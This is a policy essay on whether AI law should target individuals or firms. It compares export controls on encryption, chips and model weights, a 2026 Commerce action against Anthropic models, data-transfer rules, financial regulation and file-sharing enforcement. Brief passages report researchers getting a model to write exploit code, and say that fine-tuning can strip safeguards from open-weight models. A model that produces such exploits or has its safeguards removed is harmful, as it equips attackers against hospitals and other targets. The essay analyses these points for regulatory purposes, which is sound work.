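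A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The government had argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The court answered that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protected it. The court withdrew this ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but they never decided it because the government allowed Bernstein to publish. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

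Software companies were pressing for looser rules too, because foreign competitors could sell stronger encryption than they could. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used about 250 of the university's computers to search through them and broke such a key in three and a half hours, which showed that American products within the export limit were insecure.

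In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most encryption products to private customers after a single technical review, and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

Bernstein's supporters credit his lawsuit with this change. It probably helped, but the government never lost a final ruling in the case, and the commercial pressure was strong.

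Controls on products survived much better than controls on publication. Exporters still had to submit many products for review, needed licences for some sales to foreign governments, and could not supply embargoed countries. These duties fell mainly on companies with products to sell. The law still applied to everyone, but in practice it mostly constrained established firms, because they could lose sales and officials could contact them.

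### Why published software is outside the rules

The regulations generally exclude software and technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. The exclusion also covers material that the export itself makes public. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) gives the example of a scientist who sends a paper to a foreign journal. The scientist needs no licence, even if sending the same results in a private letter would require one.

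The exclusion has a practical reason, since a licence can do little once anyone can download a file, and a constitutional one, since requiring permission to publish severely restricts speech. Regulators can still change the exclusion. Some encryption software remains covered after publication, and in 2020 the Commerce Department made another exception for certain files that a 3D printer can use to make a gun. Regulators could write a similar exception for some AI models.

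Without such an exception, a developer may need a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign company, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The most widely shared models then receive the least control, which is odd for a law about dangerous capabilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall an open-weight model and that users can remove its safeguards with further training.

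The constitutional argument against regulating weights is weaker than it was for Snuffle. Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to communicate, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read and that mostly serve to make a machine do something. Mark and Scher reached a similar conclusion. But the law is unsettled, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts eventually require them.

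An American exception for AI models would also leave a large gap. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and US export law does not stop people in America from downloading what a Chinese company has published, so Person D could still get Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The rule on closed models' weights

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended export control to the weights of advanced closed models. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies based in the US and 18 allied countries.

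The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, so it would have covered fewer models as open-weight models improved. Because open-weight models were only months behind, a developer would have needed a licence for a given model's weights only briefly. The exemption was sensible, since there is little point in controlling weights when equivalent ones are free, but it meant that the rule could delay but not prevent the spread of a capability to individuals.

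In May 2025, two days before most of the duties would have begun, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule because it "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the rule's current status as a policy of non-enforcement. When officials wanted to restrict an AI model a year after the announcement, they had no working list entry to use.

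### The action of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations working on computer defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

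Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had found only a narrow way around the safeguards, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. On June 26, Lutnick let a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

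Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell one company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs. Lutnick's letter relied on both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers have disputed almost every step of this reasoning.

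Export controls may not cover a customer who sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer without receiving the model's weights. Mayer Brown notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members doubted BIS already had that power.

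The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can similarly reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible to argue that some of a model's answers are themselves technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool that the regulations already cover. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, so it also covered answers on subjects such as cooking.

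The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter applied to every country, and to a Canadian accountant as much as to a Russian officer. Mayer Brown calls this combination unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

The facts were also disputed. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone can run Kimi K2.7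 to check it.

If Anthropic is right, the action did little to stop an attacker like Person D, who could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 on any day that Fable 5 was unavailable. It affected law-abiding customers most.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the disagreement as a choice between two triggers for restricting a model. The first applies only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, the test that the January 2025 rule tried to apply through its allowance for open-weight models. The second applies to any model with a sensitive capability, even if the capability is common. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the broader trigger, since a government that waits for proof may act too late, but it should then apply to every model with the capability. BIS restricted only one developer's models, so in effect it used a law about items to regulate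 a single actor.

Two Democrats and two Republicans objected to this in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether Commerce had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that developers now knew BIS had tools it could use if they did not cooperate with the government before a release. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing.

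### Counting data instead of companies

The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data, which took effect in April 2025, applies similar ideas to information about people. It restricts deals that give countries of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or companies and people with close ties to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data.

The rule binds any "US person", including an individual. Its thresholds are based on the number of people or devices in the data, and they are lower for more sensitive kinds of data.

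| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| **Human genomes** | 100 people |
| **Certain other biological data, such as data on a person's proteins** | 1,000 people |
| **Biometric identifiers, such as face scans** | 1,000 people |
| **Precise location** | 1,000 devices |
| **Health data** | 10,000 people |
| **Financial data** | 10,000 people |
| **Linked identifiers, such as a device number with an email address** | 100,000 people |

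If a collection mixes several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The rule covers some data about government staff and sensitive government sites in any amount, because revealing even one official's location can be dangerous. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or names are removed.

Above these thresholds, the rule bans selling the data to the buyers it covers. It allows some other deals, such as hiring a Chinese company to process the data, if the American side meets specified security requirements. Banking, personal messages and several other activities are exempt.

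California's privacy act would not cover Person D, who is not a business. But if Person D used AI to collect face scans of 1,500 Americans and sold them to a company in Shanghai, the federal rule would apply just as it would to a large data broker. The quantity matters because it roughly measures the harm, which a seller's revenue does not.

People can still try to avoid a quantity threshold by dividing the quantity. The rule adds up a seller's deals with the same buyer over 12 months, so Person D could not sell 90 genomes in March and another 90 in June. But if ten people each sold 90 genomes to one buyer, each would stay below the threshold and the buyer would have 900. The rule separately bans evasion and conspiracy, which would cover the ten if prosecutors could prove they were working together.

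The rule also doesn't cover what Person D does with the data at home. For example, it doesn't apply if Person D identifies an anonymous writer and publishes the name, because that involves one person's data and no foreign buyer.

### Whether item rules hold better against individuals

Export rules on AI chips give the best evidence of how well controlling an item works, because chips are physical, expensive and come from very few manufacturers. People still smuggle them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

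Some of the smugglers were small operators. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Prosecutors in Florida said that a company presented as an estate agency had never dealt in property and had shipped 400 A100 chips to China.

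A law that bound only chip manufacturers or firms above a revenue threshold would not have covered most of these people. The item rule covered them from the start, and prosecutors did not have to show that they belonged to any particular class. In this respect, item rules work better against individuals than actor rules do.

These controls are no easier to enforce, though. In 2025 BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a common route for smuggled chips. S&P Global reports that BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More inspectors could help with chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers and have to be kept in a building with a large supply of electricity. They would help much less with model weights. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or could be sent abroad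 in a little over three hours on a connection of one gigabit per second.

Companies can also comply with an item rule while still defeating its purpose. The first controls on AI chips, from October 2022, applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, and sold it lawfully in China until the US changed the test a year later. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 H800s.

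Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, which are stages most users have to pass through, such as buying chips. Chips are a reasonable chokepoint for a company that wants to train a frontier model, because it needs thousands of them. But Person D needs only a few to run a model that someone else has trained, and can rent them.

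However, export control has a more basic limit for most of the harms that individuals cause with AI. Controls on exporting open models do little about misuse at home, as Just Security points out. If Person D lives in Ohio, downloads a Chinese model, runs it on a rented American computer and extorts a hospital in Cleveland, no controlled item has left the country. An item rule could cover this case only if it restricted possession or use inside the US. It would then raise the same problems of searches, free speech and lawful users as any other ban on possessing a model.

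## Combining both kinds of rule: financial law

Financial law uses both actor-based and activity-based rules. Banks have special duties because they are banks, while bans on fraud and market manipulation apply to everyone who trades. Legislators and regulators have sometimes relied mainly on one kind of rule, and each kind has failed in a different way. Finance also has two well-documented cases of individuals with the reach of an institution: a man who traded from his parents' house and a small team that wrote a program for hiding the source of money.

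### Why bank rules cover the whole firm

Suppose a bank has $20 million in cash and $80 million in long-term loans, funded by $90 million from depositors and $10 million from its owners. If depositors suddenly withdraw $50 million, the bank can pay $20 million from its cash but has to sell loans to raise the other $30 million. Buyers who know it is in a hurry might pay only 70 cents on the dollar. The bank would then have to sell loans worth about $43 million, at a loss of about $13 million. That is more than its owners put in, so the bank would be insolvent even if every borrower was going to repay.

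A firm that made the same loans with its owners' money would have no depositors to repay, so it could wait for the loans to be repaid. Restoy (2021), in *Regulating fintech*, a speech to a working group of the European Parliament, argues that the risk lenders pose to the financial system depends on whether they lend their own money, money borrowed in the markets or the public's deposits. Bank regulators therefore set minimum levels of capital and liquid assets for each bank as a whole.

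They could not get the same result by banning a few dangerous activities. Kress and colleagues point out that short-term borrowing takes many forms, and that a firm can face a run without borrowing, for example if its contracts require it to hand over more cash when prices fall. Firms also invent new activities to get around the rules.

Even a solvent trader can manipulate a market, and the law can describe the act without looking at the rest of the trader's business. US law therefore bans market manipulation for everyone, from an investment bank to a student with a trading account.

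### "Same activity, same regulation"

Banks often complain that technology companies offer payments or loans under lighter rules. They propose "same activity, same regulation", which sounds fair. Some regulators also like the idea because it would stop firms from carrying out regulated business without a licence.

Restoy, who then chaired the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, argued that the slogan works for some purposes but not others. A customer needs the same protection from a misleading loan offer whoever makes it, and laundered money does the same harm whether it passes through a bank or an app. The rules should be uniform for these purposes, and Restoy found that they mostly were. But a bank that lends out deposits is more fragile than a lender without depositors, so identical rules on lending would either leave the bank too weak or burden the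 other lender needlessly.

Borio and colleagues add that even an activity rule need not treat competitors equally. If one company handles most of a country's payments, its failure would do far more damage than a small rival's, so regulators may sensibly hold it to a higher standard for the same activity. They suggest people who use the slogan should first say whether they are worried about an activity failing or a firm failing.

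Large technology companies also combine finance with other businesses. In *Big tech regulation*, Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022) note that these companies usually offer payments through licensed subsidiaries, which must already follow the rules on payments. The licence does not cover the group's shared data and computer systems. A single breakdown in those systems could stop the payment service and disrupt the banks that rent the company's cloud computers.

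Ehrentraud and colleagues consider two remedies. Under "segregation", the company has to separate its financial business from the rest and limit how much data and technology the two share. Under "inclusion", regulators supervise the whole group, with rules mainly on its management, treatment of customers and ability to keep operating. Segregation is simpler, but regulators can tailor inclusion more closely to the risks. Inclusion is also the closer parallel for an AI developer like Lab A, because it would be hard to separate the model that serves hospitals from the one that serves everyone else.

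### Risk outside the list

Before 2008, US regulators supervised banks much more strictly than other financial firms, and a lot of risk built up in those other firms. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had about $640 billion in assets when it went bankrupt in September 2008. It funded hard-to-sell mortgage investments with short-term borrowing, much like the bank in the example but without insured deposits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme the same month, saying it was flawed because firms could opt out.

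The insurer AIG got into trouble through two businesses at once. One sold contracts that insured investors against losses on mortgage investments. The other lent out AIG's bonds for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgages. When house prices fell, the buyers of the contracts demanded collateral while the borrowers of the bonds wanted their cash back. Kress and colleagues blame AIG's near failure on the interaction between the two businesses. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue the company.

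Firms could also change class when it suited them. At the height of the crisis, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which let them borrow from the Federal Reserve (the Fed).

The Fed also had a power based on activity. A 1994 law let it ban unfair practices by all mortgage lenders, including those that were not banks. But the Fed did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, more than a year after New Century, one of the largest lenders to people with poor credit, had gone bankrupt. No federal agency regularly inspected independent lenders like New Century. Regulation by activity therefore failed because the Fed left its power mostly unused, whereas the bank rules had failed because they did not cover the right firms.

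### Silicon Valley Bank and the line at $250 billion

After the crisis, Congress required stricter supervision for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $210 billion when it failed in March 2023.

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the next morning they tried to withdraw another $100 billion. Buying government bonds and taking deposits from companies are both ordinary activities, but SVB was in danger because it did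 so much of both.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review that April with four main findings:

- SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Fed supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was as it grew.
- When they did find problems, they did not make SVB fix them quickly enough.
- The looser rules that followed the 2018 law, together with a less assertive style of supervision, made effective supervision harder.

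The fourth finding is the disputed one. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have had to pass a full test of its liquid assets. The review estimated that SVB would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. But Randal Quarles, who oversaw the changes as Barr's predecessor, denied that they had contributed to SVB's failure. Other defenders of the changes argued that SVB could easily have bought enough liquid assets to pass. The test also assumed much slower withdrawals than SVB suffered, and the Fed's stress tests at the time modelled falling rather than rising interest rates.

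A stricter test would probably have forced SVB to confront its problem earlier, but might not have saved it, because putting a firm on a list does little if its supervisors are slow to intervene. Supervisors already had 31 unresolved criticisms of SVB, about three times as many as for similar banks, so they had plenty of grounds to act without the old threshold.

SVB also grew faster than the rules applied to it tightened. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, but the tougher requirements depended on average assets over four quarters and then took effect gradually. Its first stress test would have been in 2024.

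After the bank failures of 2023, regulators planned to bring all banks above $100 billion under similar, stricter requirements, according to Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023). By 2026 policy was loosening. In August two of the three main federal bank regulators told their examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited how far back supervisors can look, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Barr, still a Fed governor, had warned in June that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a "sugar high" of lending, according to Campbell's *Fed's Barr* (2026).

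### The stability council changes direction

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, to deal with risks that no single agency covers. FSOC can place a nonbank firm under Federal Reserve supervision if two thirds of its voting members agree, including the chair. If it considers an activity risky, it can only recommend that other agencies write rules.

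FSOC's policy on which approach to try first has changed repeatedly with changes of administration (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The table draws on its *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) for the wording of each policy.

| Guidance | Where FSOC starts | Firms it placed under Fed supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **2012** | Individual firms | AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife |
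| **2019** | Activities, with firms only as a fallback | None |
| **2023** | Either | None |
| **2026 (proposed)** | Activities, with firms only as a fallback | Not yet in force |

None of the four firms is still under this supervision. General Electric's finance arm sold most of its business and FSOC released it in 2016, which suggests that a strict actor-based rule can lead a firm to become less dangerous. MetLife got out the same year by winning a court case. FSOC released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

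The 2026 proposal would make it harder to add new firms. FSOC would have to estimate how likely a firm is to get into trouble, show that the benefits of supervision justify the costs, and find a threat of severe damage to the wider economy. In 2006, few people would have thought AIG likely to fail, so the first requirement could exclude the kind of firm FSOC was created to watch.

Supporters say that starting with activities lets FSOC see risks across the whole system, avoids putting a few firms at a disadvantage to their competitors, and leaves decisions to agencies that know their markets. The fund industry welcomed the proposal in ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), though its members have an interest in avoiding Fed supervision. FSOC voted unanimously in March to propose the guidance, according to the US Treasury, and was still working on a final version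 in July (US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)). The official summary of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on a budget and earlier minutes but none on the guidance.

Kress and colleagues argue that FSOC needs both to supervise individual firms and to regulate activities. Supervising firms deals with dangerous combinations like AIG's, and it is easier to do in advance because officials can spot an important firm more easily than an activity that will turn out to matter. But it misses risks that many firms share, which a rule about an activity can address because it applies to every firm involved. For example, if 200 funds each hold $2 billion of the same kind of bond and all have to sell in the same week, they could cause a crash even though none of them looks dangerous alone.

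Kress and colleagues doubt that American regulators can make activity rules work, because each agency covers only some of the firms involved. They count one formal FSOC recommendation of this kind, made in 2012 about money market funds. The SEC eventually adopted milder reforms than FSOC had proposed. Investors rushed to leave some of these funds again in March 2020, and the Fed had to step in. Kress and colleagues warn that without its power over firms, FSOC would be a "glorified think tank". They would create a single financial stability regulator that could write activity rules itself. The 2026 proposal goes only a little way toward this, by letting FSOC ask an agency to explain its plans in writing.

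Their case against relying on activities alone is convincing, but the power to select firms for regulation has a poor record too. CIGFO, a group of government inspectors, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that FSOC's committee on selecting firms never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had no firm to consider, and other committees were still monitoring risks. But FSOC has not selected a firm in over a decade, under administrations of both parties, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

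### A trader in his parents' house

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Nearly five years later, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded American stock-index futures from his parents' house in west London.

Sarao had used a program that placed large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders were unlikely to accept them. The orders created a false impression that many people wanted to sell. On the day of the crash, they at times made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible sell orders in the main futures contract, according to US authorities.

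The laws against fraud and manipulation applied to Sarao from the start. Two months after the crash, Congress also banned this technique by name as "spoofing", which means making bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. Prosecutors did not have to show that Sarao was a bank, a fund or a registered trader. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and a civil settlement banned him from trading for life.

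But the ban did little to prevent the harm. Sarao kept trading this way for years after the crash, even though the exchange had questioned his orders. Investigators focused on him only after another trader studied the data and reported him. The civil settlement required him to pay about $38 million, but by then he had lost most of his fortune in bad and fraudulent investments, so he could pay little of it.

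It is also unclear how much Sarao contributed to the crash. The regulators' final joint report, from September 2010, emphasised one large investor's automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and did not mention him. The authorities later said only that he had contributed. His case shows that one person can put pressure on a market of that size, but not that he could have crashed it alone.

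An actor-based rule could have covered Sarao if its threshold had been based on trading volume rather than staff or revenue. In 2016 the futures regulator proposed that people with direct electronic access to an exchange should register if they traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. Sarao traded more than 60,000 on the day of the crash, so he might have had to register, while nearly all hobbyists would not have. The regulator dropped the plan in 2020.

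### When writing software might be moving money

Tornado Cash is a program that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. A user deposits a fixed sum, keeps a secret code, and later uses it to withdraw the same sum to a new account. Because many people deposit identical sums, outsiders cannot easily tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the core program, so nobody could stop it or refuse a customer.

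Money transmitters, such as companies that send cash abroad, have to register with the US Treasury. Under Treasury guidance from 2019, a business that accepts and passes on money is a transmitter, but someone who only supplies anonymising software is not. Roman Storm, a developer of such software, argued that he never held anyone's money. Judge Katherine Polk Failla let the case against him go ahead in 2024, reasoning that the criminal law on money transmission does not require control of the funds.

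In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). He could receive up to five years in prison for the conviction (DeFi Education Fund) and up to 40 if a second jury convicts him on the other two charges. He has asked Failla to acquit him. The defence says it was lawful for him to work on software that never held users' money, while prosecutors say he profited from money laundering, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*.

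The verdict is only a limited guide to the liability of programmers in general. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register and relied on the claim that he had conspired to transmit money he knew came from crime. Besides publishing code, he and his partners had also continued to run a website for the service.

In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced another of the project's developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. Later that year, a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the project's unchangeable programs as someone's property, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. The law could therefore hold people responsible for what they did, but it was harder to apply to a program that ran without them.

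Congress may settle who counts as a money transmitter. The House version of the Clarity Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, would protect developers who do not control customers' money from being treated as transmitters. The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026 (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026)). The vote was 49 to 50, and the bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026)).

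Control is a sensible test for duties such as checking customers' identities, because someone who cannot refuse a payment cannot carry them out. But the test gives developers a reason to give up control of a dangerous tool. Similarly, if an AI law puts duties only on companies that can monitor their users, a developer can avoid them by publishing a model's weights. Legislators could reduce this incentive by adding a duty that applies before release, while the developer still has a choice.

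### Duties that grow with function and size

Registration rules for advisers and money transmitters cover individuals as well as companies, but they impose more requirements on those who do more business. The table gives the main US rules in simplified form.

| Who | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone who trades** | Any trade | No fraud or manipulation |
| **Small investment adviser** | Advises others for pay; usually manages less than $100 million | Registers with a state |
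| **Large investment adviser** | Usually manages at least $110 million | Registers with the SEC, which can inspect it |
| **Adviser only to private funds** | Manages less than $150 million in the US | Reports to the SEC without fully registering |
| **Money transmitter** | Moves other people's money as a business, in any amount | Registers with the Treasury, guards against money laundering and reports suspicious payments |

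Whether these rules apply depends first on what someone does. Someone who invests only their own savings is not an adviser, however rich they are, and someone who occasionally passes on money for a friend without making a profit is not a money transmitter. A corner shop that acts only as an agent for a registered transmitter does not have to register separately, because the transmitter keeps a list of its agents.

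Size then decides how much an adviser must do and which authority is in charge. Money transmitters have to register regardless of size, because criminals can split a large sum into many small payments. Some of their duties depend instead on the size of the payment. For example, they generally have to record and pass on details about the sender for transfers of $3,000 or more.

The adviser rules also keep firms from changing class too often. An adviser may register with the SEC once it manages $100 million in assets, must register at $110 million, and can stay registered until its assets fall below $90 million. An adviser whose assets move between $95 million and $105 million with the stock market therefore does not have to change regulators every year.

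### What AI law can borrow

The most useful feature of financial law is its layering of rules. An AI law could ban harmful acts for everyone, including Person D. It could also require registration from people who provide risky services to others on a large scale, and reserve close supervision for the developers that spend the most on AI. Firm C would then have few duties if it adapted a model for its own use and more if it rented out hacking agents to thousands of customers.

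AI legislators could also set different thresholds for entering and leaving a class, as the adviser rules do. With a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending, a developer might join the top class at $1.1 billion and leave it at $900 million. SVB's growth shows the risk of averaging a firm's size over long periods before duties begin, since an AI laboratory can grow even faster than a bank. FSOC's experience suggests that a body responsible for spotting dangerous uses of AI should have the power to write rules about them, or at least make another agency respond.

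Shared risks matter in AI too. If thousands of small businesses use agents built on the same open-weight model, one flaw could make all the agents act wrongly at once, much like the 200 funds that sell the same bond. Regulators could not realistically supervise each business, but a rule about how anyone connects such agents to payment systems could cover them all.

Capital requirements are much harder to copy for AI. A bank's loans, deposits and losses are all measured in dollars, so a regulator can say how much of the owners' money should fund a given set of loans. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of a model or the strength of a developer's safeguards. A regulator can ask Lab A to set money aside for damages, but cannot calculate how much security would offset a given level of hacking ability in its model.

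Financial authorities can also stop or undo some harm, whereas a hospital cannot undo the theft of its patients' records. During the 2010 crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The case against Sarao depended on the exchange's record of every order he placed, which let investigators reconstruct his trading years later. He could not have traded there without a broker and the exchange. Users of a commercial AI service leave similar records with the company that runs it, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home may leave none.

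## Reaching individuals through their suppliers

A ban that applies to everyone still needs someone to enforce it. When offenders far outnumber investigators, legislators often turn to the businesses that offenders depend on. AI companies already check who may use their models for advanced hacking or biology, mostly without any law requiring it, but a supplier can only stop people who still need what it supplies.

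Suppose prosecutors can win 1,000 cases a year, and each conviction costs the offender $20,000. With 2,000 offenders, each has a 50 percent chance of conviction and an expected penalty of $10,000. With 200,000 offenders, the chance falls to 0.5 percent and the expected penalty to $100. To restore the original deterrent, courts would have to impose a $2 million penalty on each convicted person, which hardly anyone could pay. The lower risk may also attract more offenders, which would lower the risk further.

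### Suing music fans one at a time

Copying music on a large scale once required a business with equipment and a way to distribute the copies. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, the internet law scholar Zittrain (2006) explains that the internet let individuals copy music this way together, through small favours among friends and strangers. In 1997 Congress let prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works without seeking a profit. But it did not fund enforcement to match, and copying did not return to its earlier level.

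Record companies then sued individuals directly. In September 2003 their trade association, the RIAA, announced lawsuits against 261 people who had shared songs on peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers send files directly to each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the campaign. EFF's *RIAA v. The People* reports that after five years the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people. Most of those it sued settled for $3,000 to $11,000.

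More than 20 million Americans were still using file-sharing software six months after the first lawsuits. If all of them were potential targets, the industry pursued about one in 670 over five years. The expected cost of sharing would then be $4.50 to $16.50 per person, or roughly $1 to $3 a year. Apple was selling songs for 99 cents each at the time. The industry targeted only people who offered files to others, so their risk was higher. If there were 2 million of them, their expected cost would be $45 to $165 each over the five years.

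Raising the penalties was not realistic. One court ordered Cecilia Gonzalez, a mother of five who had just lost her job, to pay $22,500, nearly a year of her wages. A jury found Jammie Thomas liable for $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, though the judge later ordered a new trial.

The evidence on whether the lawsuits reduced sharing is mixed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004) reported that the share of American internet users who downloaded music had halved since the lawsuits began. But this figure came from a telephone survey, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit to something that could get them sued. A company that monitored the networks found that traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005.

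The traffic data is better evidence of what people did, but the lawsuits may still have had an effect, since sharing might have grown even faster without them. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, accepted that the lawsuits had deterred some people, perhaps by leading them to share more privately, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). The campaign probably discouraged some open sharing without coming close to stopping it.

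Even these lawsuits depended on a supplier. The RIAA could see which internet address offered a song, but only the internet provider knew whose address it was. The RIAA also made mistakes. It sued Sarah Ward, a grandmother who used a Macintosh, for sharing rap music with a program that ran only on Windows.

Hacking a hospital is much more serious than copying a song, so police will spend more on each case. Someone who attacks a hundred companies also leaves more traces than someone who shares a hundred songs. Attackers should therefore be more likely to get caught than people who share songs, but their chance of getting caught will still fall if AI increases the number of attackers faster than governments add investigators.

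### When a third party should be responsible

The Harvard law professor Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise someone who did not commit a wrong but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate. An accountant who can refuse to approve false accounts is one such gatekeeper. Kraakman set four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties against the offenders do not deter it.
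2. The gatekeeper does not have enough reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, even if offenders would prefer to deal with someone else.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers. The third condition explains much of what happened to file sharing. Napster, the first popular service, depended on a central index, so a court could shut it down. Its users moved to other networks, and many of the later ones had no central service to shut down. EFF notes that one unemployed programmer did most of the work on BitTorrent, one of the most successful.

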